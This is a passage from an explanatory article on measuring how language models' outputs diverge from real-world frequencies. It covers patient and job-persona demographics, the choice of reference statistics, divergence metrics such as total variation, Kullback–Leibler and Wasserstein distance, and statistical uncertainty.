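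Zack and colleagues also tested whether the US was a fair reference for prompts that named no country. Adding that the user was a medical educator in the United States made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4's default patient was already American. Mentioning Canada or Norway produced many more White patients for most conditions, even though, they say, Canada is more racially diverse than the United States. Telling GPT-4 to consider how the disease is distributed across groups hardly changed the results. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every condition.

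*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 test on two newer models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used the same 18 conditions, stated in the prompts that the patients were in the US, and collected 36,000 descriptions. They subtracted the real share of patients from the model's share, so if 60 percent of a model's HIV patients were Black and the real figure was 40 percent, the gap would be +20 points. They treated gaps of more than 20 points as significant.

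| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The median is the middle value across the conditions, and the gaps varied widely between them. For o3-mini, the gap for Black patients ranged from −12 to +75 points. o3-mini's descriptions underrepresented women by a median of 27 points, and DeepSeek-R1's by 23.

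Both newer models did worse than GPT-4 on race, but the comparison is imperfect. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model, and only the newer models' main prompts mentioned the US. Mentioning the US should have helped the newer models, so the lack of improvement is probably real. The researchers also reused the earlier paper's reference figures, which makes the three models easier to compare, but any error in those figures affects all three results.

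They then read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 of the descriptions. When choosing the patient, the model wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but it never used any figures. Twenty is a small sample, and written reasoning may not show what determined the choice. Still, choosing a patient because the disease is more prevalent in their group would be the conditioning mistake from the invented town. There, a model that relied on "more prevalent in" would choose group A, while one that always wrote the most common kind of patient would choose group B.

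The two habits may explain different parts of the results. Both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender made up most of the real patients, as would happen if they always described the most common kind of patient. The excess of Black patients is harder to explain that way, because a group that makes up 12 percent of the population would be the largest group of patients only if its risk were several times higher than everyone else's.

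### When the official figure is wrong

Official figures can miss people, and they rarely miss every group equally. Suppose that doctors in the invented town never diagnose 20 of the 60 cases in group A, perhaps because people there see a doctor less often. The records would show 40 patients from group A and 80 from group B, which puts group A's share at 33 percent instead of 43. A model that got the true share exactly right would seem to overrepresent group A by ten points. (Police records have a similar weakness, which the section on violence covers.)

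International figures can leave out whole countries. UNESCO compared teachers with principals in about 70 countries that had data on both. Women made up 69 percent of primary teachers in those countries, almost the same as the world average. But they made up 68 percent of secondary teachers, against a world average of 56 percent, because poorer countries were less likely to have data. The missing data also made it look as though women held about half of secondary principals' posts, when the real share was closer to a third. UNESCO noticed the problem because it had a better figure to check against. A researcher who only downloaded the principals' data would have missed it.

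Some groups are missing from the data because the survey had no category for them. The US teacher survey asked teachers only whether they were male or female, so it cannot provide a share for non-binary teachers. Labor statistics often have the same limitation. If a model writes three non-binary teachers in a hundred stories, a researcher has no figure to compare them with, and should say so if they are dropped from the comparison. Docking and colleagues' categories also left out Native American and multiracial patients, and treated Hispanic as a race. US statistics usually treat it as an ethnicity, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that Hispanic people may be of any race. Adding the Bureau's Hispanic figure to its racial figures would therefore count some people twice.

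Official tables also often give race and gender separately, which leaves no figure for Black women or Asian men. Multiplying the two shares gives the right answer only if the balance of men and women is the same in every racial group. US public school teachers come close to this. Women make up 77 percent of them and Black people 6 percent, so multiplying gives 4.6 percent for Black women. A National Center for Education Statistics table that combines the categories gives 4.7 percent. In an occupation where most Black workers are women and most White workers are men, multiplying would give the wrong figure, and detecting the error would require a combined table.

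The 2025 table may not be comparable with the 2024 table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics averaged only 11 months for 2025 because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting data in October. It also adopted a new classification of industries in January 2025 without revising the earlier figures. If a researcher compares a model's predictions with both tables, the gap between the predicted and published figures might therefore change because of these changes in the statistics.

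### What people believe

The public's estimate is another possible reference, but it can be far from the official count. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (Eminente, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans estimated that 41 percent of the population was Black and 29 percent was Asian, when the actual shares were 12 and 6 percent.

Their own survey, from mid-2024, asked 866 Americans to estimate the racial makeup of their neighborhood, city, state and country. The researchers added up each person's estimates for Black, Asian, Hispanic and other non-White people, and counted the total as too high if it was more than 1.1 times the census figure. More than half of both White and non-White respondents overestimated for their state and the country. Fewer overestimated for their neighborhood and city, but the share was still above 40 percent. Non-White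 respondents overestimated more often than White respondents for the neighborhood and the country, but less often for the state.

Eminente and colleagues think people judge their local area by the people they know and the whole country by what they see in the media. White respondents with non-White friends, relatives or colleagues were more likely to overestimate locally, while those who noticed a lot of news about non-White people were more likely to overestimate nationally. People who often followed the news were more accurate overall, and heavy users of social media were less accurate. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what caused the errors.

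A model asked for the Black share of the US population should answer about 12 percent, but a model asked to simulate survey respondents should answer closer to 41 percent. In the second case, 12 percent would be a poor simulation even though it is correct. The same output can therefore score well against one reference and badly against the other. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* used both, which is sensible as long as each result is labeled with its reference, because a model that matches people's beliefs may only have learned their mistakes.

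### Stating the reference

Eminente and colleagues cite table B03002, "Hispanic or Latino Origin by Race", in the five-year tables of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2024, so anyone can look up their official figures. A study of a language model should be at least as precise and also state the category, the unit and the direction of the percentage. For the teacher stories, a full reference might read as follows.

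> The comparison uses 89 percent as the share of US public elementary school teachers who were women in the 2020–21 school year. The percentage is based on a head count of full-time and part-time teachers, classed as elementary by the grades they teach, and excludes those who teach only prekindergarten. It comes from the National Teacher and Principal Survey, as reported in table 209.22 of the Digest of Education Statistics 2022.

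The study should show the prompt next to the real-world figure, so that readers can check whether the model had any reason to write about American elementary schools. It should also say how the researchers handled outputs that fit none of the official categories, and give the margin of error if the figure comes from a sample survey. Because agencies revise their tables, the study should include the official numbers as well as any link to them. If another reference would have been just as reasonable, the researchers should report the gap for that one too. For the invented teacher stories, the gaps would be −4 points for the US and +17 for the world.

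## How the size of a divergence is calculated

Once researchers have a predicted frequency and a reference, they still have to express the gap as a number, and the formula they choose can decide which errors look serious. Suppose 0.05 percent of real households have a serious fire in a year, but 5 percent of the households in a model's stories do. Suppose also that women are 50 percent of the people in some job, but 60 percent of the people who do that job in the stories. (All these figures are invented.)

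| Measure | Fires (0.05% real, 5% model) | Women (50% real, 60% model) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4.95 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 100 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 105 | 1.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.0495 | 0.10 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, world to model | 0.048 nats | 0.020 nats |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, model to world | 0.182 nats | 0.020 nats |

The error about women is twice as large as the error about fires when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as a ratio or in nats.

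### Points and ratios

If *p* is the real share and *q* is the model's share, the difference is 100(*q* − *p*) percentage points. It shows how many outputs would have to change to match the real share. A thousand stories would contain about 50 too many fires and 100 too many women. But the difference doesn't show how common the event really is. A rise from 50 to 54.95 percent is the same 4.95 points as the rise in fires, but hardly any reader would notice it.

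The ratio, *q*/*p*, shows that someone who took the stories literally would think fires were 100 times as common as they are. It doesn't show the absolute size of the error, since a model that gives a one-in-ten-million event a frequency of one in 100,000 is also wrong by a factor of 100. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The share of households without a fire falls from 99.95 percent in reality to 95 percent in the stories, a ratio of about 0.95, which makes the same error look small.

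The odds ratio avoids that last problem. The odds of an event are its share divided by the share of everything else, so the odds ratio is [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Counting households without a fire instead of those with one changes the odds ratio from 105 to 1/105, which is a divergence of the same size in the opposite direction.

### Comparing whole distributions

Jobs, races and income bands have more than two categories, so researchers often want one number for the whole set of shares. Total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues used for survey answers, is

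TV = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where the sum runs over the categories. The half is there because an output that moves from one category to another changes two shares. For a yes-or-no event, the distance is just the difference in points divided by 100. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that some authors leave out the half, which doubles every value.

Total variation distance doesn't show which categories the model gets wrong. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides the categories, because merging them can lower the distance but never raise it.

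Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model's frequencies would serve someone who used them to predict real cases:

D(P‖Q) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

P is the reference distribution and Q is the model's. The divergence is the training penalty from the coin example, calculated with real-world shares instead of the text's, minus the lowest possible value of that penalty. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

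- Fires: 0.0005 × ln(0.0005/0.05) + 0.9995 × ln(0.9995/0.95) = −0.002 + 0.051, or about 0.048
- Women: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.091 + 0.112, or about 0.020

The fires score higher because the model underestimated the share of households without a fire by about five percentage points, which accounts for almost all of the 0.048. The model also overestimated the frequency of fires by a factor of 100. If real fires were ten times rarer and the model's prediction stayed the same, that factor would be 1,000, but the divergence would rise only to 0.051. The divergence therefore barely reflects the factor by which a model overestimates a rare event.

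Swapping P and Q can also change the divergence. It raises the divergence for fires from 0.048 to 0.182 but leaves the one for women at 0.020. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that such a swap could change a study's conclusion about how well a model represents people. If a model never produces an event that does happen, D(P‖Q) is infinite, however rare the event is. Partly for this reason, *SimBench*, a 2025 test of how well 45 models predict people's answers in surveys and experiments, uses total variation.

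Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M, and taking ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M). It gives 0.016 nats for the fires and 0.005 for the women. Researchers use "JSD" for two different quantities, so readers have to check the definition. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses it for this divergence, while *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it for the square root, which would turn 0.016 into 0.13.

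### Categories with an order

None of these measures takes into account that some categories are closer together than others. Suppose two models each describe too few people in the lowest of four income bands.

| Income band | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Lower middle | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Upper middle | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Highest | 10% | 10% | 20% |
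| Total variation distance | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Model A moved a tenth of the population up one band, while model B moved a tenth from the bottom band to the top. Total variation gives them the same score. Wasserstein distance multiplies each share that has to move by the number of bands it has to cross, and finds the cheapest way to do it. For ordered categories, the result is a sum of differences between running totals:

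W = Σ |*Fₖ* − *Gₖ*|

Here *Fₖ* is the reference share in band *k* and all the bands below it, and *Gₖ* is the model's. For model B, the running totals are 20, 60 and 80 percent against 30, 70 and 90, so W is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the distance to run from 0 to 1, which here would mean dividing W by three, the number of steps from the bottom band to the top.

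Wasserstein distance treats every step between income bands as equal, although moving from the third band to the fourth could mean a few thousand dollars or several million. Measuring the distance in dollars requires a figure for the typical income in the top band, which usually has no upper limit. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a population that is too rich can score the same as one that is too poor.

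The difference between averages shows the direction of a divergence but can hide large differences in how the answers are distributed. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered a 2022 survey, including a five-point question on whether vaccines are safe. The average prediction of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.05 points from the real average, but the model put 63 percent of people in a single category and 1 percent in the neutral one, which 26 percent of the real people had chosen. Its Wasserstein distance was 0.38, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary statistical model that used the same six facts about each person.

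*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated business decisions, reports errors in the average and errors in the spread separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as Gemini's mostly did. GPT-5.4-mini's average was 0.67 points too high, and its Wasserstein distance was also 0.67. The two numbers match when all the misplaced answers are wrong in the same direction.

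### Order alone

Rank correlation asks only whether the model puts things in the right order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of items and *dᵢ* is the difference between an item's rank in the model and its rank in the world. (This form assumes no ties.) The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. A model that gave every rare event 100 times its real rate would still score 1.

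Rank correlation can make a model look more accurate than it is, because it compares only the order of values. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 between real salaries and those in four models' job personas, although all four models greatly overestimated pay in prestigious jobs such as chief executive. Knowing which job pays more may be enough for someone choosing between two careers, but planning a budget requires accurate salary figures.

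### When a gap is large

Different measures often agree about which model is best overall. *SimBench* scores eight models on total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and rank correlation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, came first on all three measures, and Llama-3.1-405B came last. GPT-4.1 was third on two of the measures and fifth on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but only by 0.001. The reported correlation between total variation and rank correlation is −0.57. It was probably calculated across individual questions, because the models' averages on the two measures agree much more closely than that. If so, the choice of measure matters more for a study of one event than for an average over thousands of questions.

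To judge whether a distance is large, researchers need something to compare it with. *SimBench* uses a guess that gives every answer an equal share, U:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A score of 100 means the prediction matches perfectly, and 0 means it is no better than equal shares. In practice, the denominator is an average over each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

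A model's divergence from people can also be compared with how much people differ from each other. The German parliamentary study compared labels that people and models gave to the debates. With detailed labels, the combined models were 0.49 away from the human labels in total variation, compared with 0.45 between human annotators and 0.75 for random labels. With broader labels, the models' distance fell to 0.32, but the distance between annotators fell further, to 0.19, so the models were no longer almost as close to the human labels as people were to each other.

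All of these measures can also miss errors in how traits go together. A model could write the right share of women and the right share of engineers while making every engineer a man. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making a small model answer like a particular group. Training the model on text written by that group brought it closer to the real answers on individual questions. Describing the group in the prompt was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, though neither method did this well.

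### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

An average gap across many jobs can hide two different errors. The model may write too many women in every job, or it may write too many women in mostly female jobs and too many men in mostly male ones. A regression, which fits a line through the results for all the jobs, can separate the two errors.

| Real share of women | Model's share | Difference | Real log-odds | Model's log-odds |
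|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | −6 points | −2.20 | −3.18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points | 0 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 98% | +8 points | 2.20 | 3.89 |

The average difference is +4 points, which suggests that the model writes slightly too many women, even though it writes too few in the male-dominated job.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. They are 0 at 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. They also stretch out the ends of the scale, where a few points matter more. Going from 90 to 98 percent raises the odds from 9 to 49, while going from 50 to 58 percent raises them only from 1 to 1.4. The line is

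ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = α + β ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

A perfectly accurate model would have α = 0 and β = 1. Because the real log-odds in the example average zero, the least-squares intercept α is the average of the model's log-odds, about 0.37. The slope β is the sum of the products of the real and model log-odds, divided by the sum of the squared real log-odds. This gives 15.53/9.66, or about 1.61.

The slope means that the model exaggerates the differences between jobs, making them about 1.6 times as large as the real ones on the log-odds scale. The intercept gives the systematic shift. For a job that is half female, the model predicts a female share of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.37), or about 59 percent, which is about 9 points too high.

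The size of the shift depends on where the researcher measures it. On this line, the model is accurate for a job that is about 35 percent female. It writes too few women into jobs below that point and too many into jobs above it. Van der Linden and colleagues measure the shift at the median job, which was about 36 percent female in their data. Measured there, the same line would give the invented model a shift of half a point instead of 9. Psychologists use this kind of line to describe how people misjudge probabilities. One version, used in *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, replaces the intercept with the point where the two probabilities agree.

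The approach comes from Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They compared the share of women in Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 with US labor statistics. One regression used log-odds on both sides, as above. The other predicted the log-odds of women in the images from the raw share of women in the occupation, which gives an S-shaped curve when converted back to shares. The S-shaped curve fitted somewhat better (p = 0.06), and they took this as some evidence of exaggeration.

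That evidence is fairly weak, and the comparison is an awkward test because a log-odds line with a slope above 1 is also S-shaped. Testing whether the slope exceeds 1 would be more direct. Their evidence for a shift is stronger. For a job that was half female, the intercept was −0.26, which converts to about 44 percent women in the images (they report about 45), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 48 percent.

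Slopes from the two regressions are not comparable. With raw shares, the three invented jobs give a slope of 8.8, and a perfectly accurate model would have a slope of 5.5, not 1. The slope of 13.26 that van der Linden and colleagues report for women appears to come from a regression on raw shares, so it is not comparable to the 1.61 above. They separately report how far each slope is from parity, by which they mean a match with the labor statistics.

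van der Linden and colleagues expanded Kay and colleagues' scheme into five patterns. The table applies them to three jobs that are 10, 50 and 90 percent female, using invented intercepts and slopes.

| Pattern | Intercept α | Slope β | Model's shares of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0 | 1 | 10%, 50%, 90% |
| Stereotype exaggeration | 0 | 1.5 | 4%, 50%, 96% |
| Stereotype reduction | 0 | 0.5 | 25%, 50%, 75% |
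| Overrepresentation | 0.5 | 1 | 15%, 62%, 94% |
| Underrepresentation | −0.5 | 1 | 6%, 38%, 85% |

A model can show more than one pattern, as in the worked example. The patterns' names can also mislead, because a nearly flat line counts as "stereotype reduction" even if it is flat because the model almost never writes a Black worker in any job. Pooling models can mislead too. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled four models, they estimated a shift of −6.1 points for women, but separate regressions gave positive shifts for three of the four.

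The regression also doesn't show whether a model generated varied workers from a skewed distribution or the same kind of worker every time. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore report the share of the most common group in each job and the Shannon entropy, −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*. For two groups, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90/10 split and 0 if everyone belongs to one group, regardless of which group is larger.

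When a model always writes the same gender, the share of women is 0 or 100 percent and its log-odds are infinite. Some researchers add half a case to each count, but the slope then depends partly on how many stories they collected, since 0 women in 100 stories gives log-odds of −5.3 and 0 in 10,000 gives −9.9. Fitting a logistic regression to the counts avoids this.

### How certain the number is

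A share *q* from *n* separate outputs has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]. Measuring the rate of a rare event precisely therefore takes a very large sample. If a model's true rate of fires is 0.05 percent, 200 stories will contain no fire about 90 percent of the time, and it takes about 200,000 stories to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. If the model's rate is 5 percent, 200 stories will contain about ten fires. A small study can therefore detect that a model greatly exaggerates a rare event, but not that it leaves the event out. Counting several characters per story reduces the error less than the larger count suggests, because characters in the same story are not independent.

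A trait that never appears in a sample of a model's output may still have a rate above zero. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of people that included their politics, religion and other traits. When a trait never appeared, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate was 7.13 percent with 50 profiles and 0.76 percent with 500. These limits match Wilson's formula for a zero count, 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²). When the prompts stated that a person was Black, GPT-4o-mini made none of 50 people conservative, but this did not differ significantly from the real-world share used for comparison.

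A reference taken from a survey also has chance error. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that some groups in its survey data have about 15 respondents and others about 350. For an answer that half of a group gives, the standard error is 13 percentage points with 15 respondents and under 3 with 350. Chance errors never cancel out in a distance, which is why Arabi and colleagues subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would have.

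Whoever labels the outputs also makes mistakes. If a labeling program catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the measured rate will be

measured = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)

Suppose the program catches every fire (*s* = 1) but wrongly flags 1 percent of the stories without one (*f* = 0.01). If 0.05 percent of a model's stories contain a fire, the measured rate will be 1.05 percent, which is 21 times too high and nearly all labeling error. For an event in half of the stories, the same program would be off by half a percentage point. Researchers can estimate *s* and *f* by having people check a sample of the labels, then correct the rate with *q* = (measured − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), but the estimate of *f* has to be very precise when the event is rare.

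Kay and colleagues had three people label each image and used the majority label. They dropped searches in which fewer than 80 percent of the images had a majority label. One was "firefighter", where many images were dark silhouettes that some people marked as male. They also did not ask whether the person in an image actually had the job, because the answer might depend on whether the labeler thought a woman could do that job. A language model used as a labeler could introduce the same stereotypes that the study is meant to measure.

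Collecting more outputs from the same prompt doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. van der Linden and colleagues collected 10,000 personas per job from most of their models, which makes the standard error at most half a percentage point, but every persona came from the same prompt template. If results typically vary by 10 points between equally reasonable prompts, an average over ten prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points, however many outputs each prompt produced.

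Huang and Lee found that the measured distance varies with the wording of the prompt and between runs of the same prompt. When they gave people's income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount, the Wasserstein distance on vaccine safety rose by 0.118 for GPT-5.4-mini and fell by 0.132 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they repeated the original prompt one to two months later, the distance fell by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude. With a more formal prompt, Claude's predictions about trust in federal oversight of vaccines agreed better with individual people's answers by one measure, but their overall distribution was worse.

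Researchers who make many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. Comparing five groups in 41 jobs across four models takes 820 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 41 of them would look significant even if every model were perfectly accurate. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the results counted as significant. Researchers sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its place in the order, and count it and all those before it as significant. In Huang and Lee's study, ten of 24 changes in individual agreement looked significant before correction, seven after Benjamini–Hochberg and five after Bonferroni.

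With very large samples, these corrections remove few significant results. With 10,000 personas, a three-point gap at 50 percent is six standard errors and would remain significant after either correction, though a reader of the personas would hardly notice it. Wang and colleagues therefore report an effect size next to each test, *h* = 2 arcsin √*q* − 2 arcsin √*p*, which does not grow with the sample size. *h* is 0.41 for the invented fires and 0.20 for the women.

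## Jobs, gender, race and age

Researchers often compare models with the world on jobs, because labor agencies publish the sex and race breakdown of workers in hundreds of occupations. In one of the largest comparisons, van der Linden and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million personas for 41 US occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each prompt asked for a profile of someone in a named job in the United States, and the model filled in a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The researchers compared the personas with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

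### One gender per job

In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all their personas the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99 percent of its personas the same gender. Gemini's personas varied more, with 89 percent sharing a gender, but all four models produced much less gender variety than real jobs have.

In 137 of the 164 combinations of job and model, most of the personas had the same gender as most of the real workers. A habit of always describing the most common kind of worker could explain those results, but not the other 27, where the majority gender was reversed. In 20 of the 27, most of the personas were women, although most of the real workers are men. About 23 percent of US chefs are women, but women made up 59 to 100 percent of the chef personas across the four models. Ten of the 27 reversals came from Gemini. Women made up 85 percent of its software developers and 78 percent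 of its engineers, compared with 20 and 15 percent in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that Google overcorrected when it tuned Gemini to produce more diverse people.

Their regressions show how sharply the models separate jobs. The table gives the share of women that each fitted line predicts for three jobs, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Real share of women | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral-medium |
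|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| 36% | 28% | 47% | 43% |
| 46% | 44% | 80% | 84% |

The first and last jobs differ by 20 points in reality. On GPT-4's line they differ by 63 points, and on Gemini's by 27.

The middle row is for the median job, where 36 percent of workers are women, so it shows each model's systematic shift. In that row, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek overrepresent women by 7 to 11 points, and Gemini underrepresents them by about 8. The four shifts average about +5 points, so the pooled estimate of −6 is puzzling. The version of the paper published in June 2026 keeps that estimate without explaining it.

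The likely cause is the regression method, which gives less weight to occupations that strongly influence the fitted line. For Gemini, those probably include engineers and software developers, where it adds the most women. An ordinary regression in the appendix gives an estimate of about +1 point for Gemini's shift, but the true shift could be zero. Averaged over all the jobs, the personas also include slightly too many women. The negative pooled figure is therefore weak evidence that these models underrepresent women.

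The real pay gap between men and women is almost absent from the personas. Across the occupations with enough data, the median real gap is $7,592 a year in favor of men. The median gap in the personas was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. The comparison covers at most 24 jobs per model because it includes only jobs for which the model wrote both male and female personas.

### More women, in the same order

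Stories can lean towards women even more than personas do. In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked six fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to begin a story about a character in each of 100 occupations. They sent each prompt 75 times and inferred the character's gender from the name, using software that was correct in 98 percent of the stories they checked. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 58 occupations, and men in five. The median occupation is 47 percent male in US labor statistics, but less than 20 percent male in every model's stories.

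The paper appears to be an earlier version of *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, so the two should probably not count as separate evidence. In the version with 106 occupations, women exceeded 80 percent in only 35, which suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the choice of models and jobs. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in *More of the Same*, with more women than men across occupations in the personas and biographies that models generated.

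Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations by their share of men in the stories. They compared this ranking with one from labor statistics and another from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. For all six models, the ranking was closer to the people's ranking than to the one from labor statistics. This is compatible with the first result, which concerns the level of women's representation, even though the people's ratings leaned slightly towards men, because comparing rankings takes into account only the order of the jobs.

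Suppose people believe that three jobs are 10, 50 and 90 percent female. The table shows what a model would write if it started from those beliefs and added a shift of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, first with a slope of 1 and then with a slope of 1.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What people believe | Shift only | Shift and steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10% women | 33% | 14% |
| 50% women | 82% | 82% |
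| 90% women | 98% | 99% |

The shift adds women to every job without changing the order of the jobs, so the rank correlation with people's beliefs is 1 in both columns. The steeper slope keeps the most male job male, much as a few occupations stayed male in the real stories. If labor statistics put the three jobs in a different order, the model's order would match the stereotype's better than the workforce's, even though the model wrote far more women than either would suggest.

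However, the evidence that models follow stereotypes more closely than the workforce is fairly weak. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of jobs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.68 with people's ratings and 0.59 with the labor statistics. If there are no ties, the model ordered about 84 percent of the pairs the same way as people and about 79 percent the same way as the statistics. For Llama 3.2, the difference was only about two points. The labor statistics also combine some jobs that people rated separately, such as writer and author, which alone could lower the agreement. The large excess of women is much harder to attribute to details like these.

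The lean towards women does not hold in every language and task. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 leaned towards men when they had to choose between the Chinese words for "he" and "she" in 20 workplace sentences about each of 72 occupations. For a job that was half female in China's 2010 census, the fitted share of "she" was 48 percent for DeepSeek and 43 percent for Qwen. DeepSeek's 95 percent interval ran from 44 to 53 percent, so its lean may be due to chance. Both models also exaggerated the differences in gender balance between jobs. Women were 73 percent of accountants in the census, but Qwen chose "she" for accountants 92 percent of the time.

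DeepSeek's next version, V3.1, overrepresented women in the median job when it generated American personas in English. The two tests differ in language, task and reference, so the change of direction has several possible explanations. Chinese writers often use the word for "he" when they don't know someone's sex, which could explain part of the change. The models in the Chinese test also ran at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so their percentages aren't sampled frequencies in the usual sense. The answers varied mainly because the sentences and the order of the options varied.

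### Race and ethnicity

The gaps for race are larger. Averaged over the 41 occupations and four models, White workers' share was 31 percentage points below the real figure and Black workers' share was 9 points below. Hispanic workers' share was 17 points too high and Asian workers' share was 12 points too high.

These gaps add up to −11 points rather than zero because the official Hispanic figure overlaps with the racial ones, which brings the official shares to more than 100 percent. The models could give a persona several labels but almost always gave one. The official figures imply that about a third of cooks belong to two of the groups, but the models wrote almost no such cooks. If most of the overlap consists of Hispanic workers who also count as White, the difference in labeling explains about a third of the White shortfall, but not the rest.

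Averages over all jobs also don't show where the gaps occur. The table lists these averages alongside each model's shift at the median job for each group, in percentage points.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over jobs, all models | −31 | −9 | +17 | +12 |
| GPT-4, median job | −24 | −11 | +5 | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5, median job | −44 | −11 | +7 | +13 |
| Mistral-medium, median job | −35 | −11 | +13 | −4 |
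| DeepSeek V3.1, median job | −18 | −11 | −1 | −4 |

Three of the four models write slightly too few Asian workers in the median job. The large average excess comes from particular occupations. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists exceeded the real share by 87 percentage points, and that of DeepSeek's librarians by 82. These regressions give less weight to outlying jobs, so the contrast with the average partly results from the method, but it shows that the average excess is a poor description of most jobs.

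All four models portrayed nearly every housekeeper as Hispanic, exceeding the real share by about 48 percentage points. Gemini also portrayed 96 percent of cooks as Hispanic.

The shortfall of Black workers is different because it occurs in most occupations. Black people hold about 11 percent of the positions in the median job, but the fitted lines put their share at less than half a percent in all four models. In GPT-4's personas they appeared mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. The gap of 9 points is smaller than the 31 points for White workers, but it removes most Black workers because their actual share is small, while many White workers remain.

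GPT-4 made the opposite error in the medical test by Zack and colleagues, where it described far too many Black patients for several diseases. So whether a model overrepresents or underrepresents a group can depend on the subject of the prompt.

Gemini's personas were almost as racially varied as the real workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 against 1.32, but they also had the largest shortfall of White workers among the four models, so variety doesn't guarantee accuracy. The other models' personas were much less varied. In half of the occupations, at least 97 percent of DeepSeek's personas belonged to a single racial group. Always choosing the most common kind of worker would make most American jobs entirely White, so it can't explain why all four models produced too few White workers. Something else must affect which group a model chooses, and the similar errors across companies suggest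 that at least part of the cause is shared.

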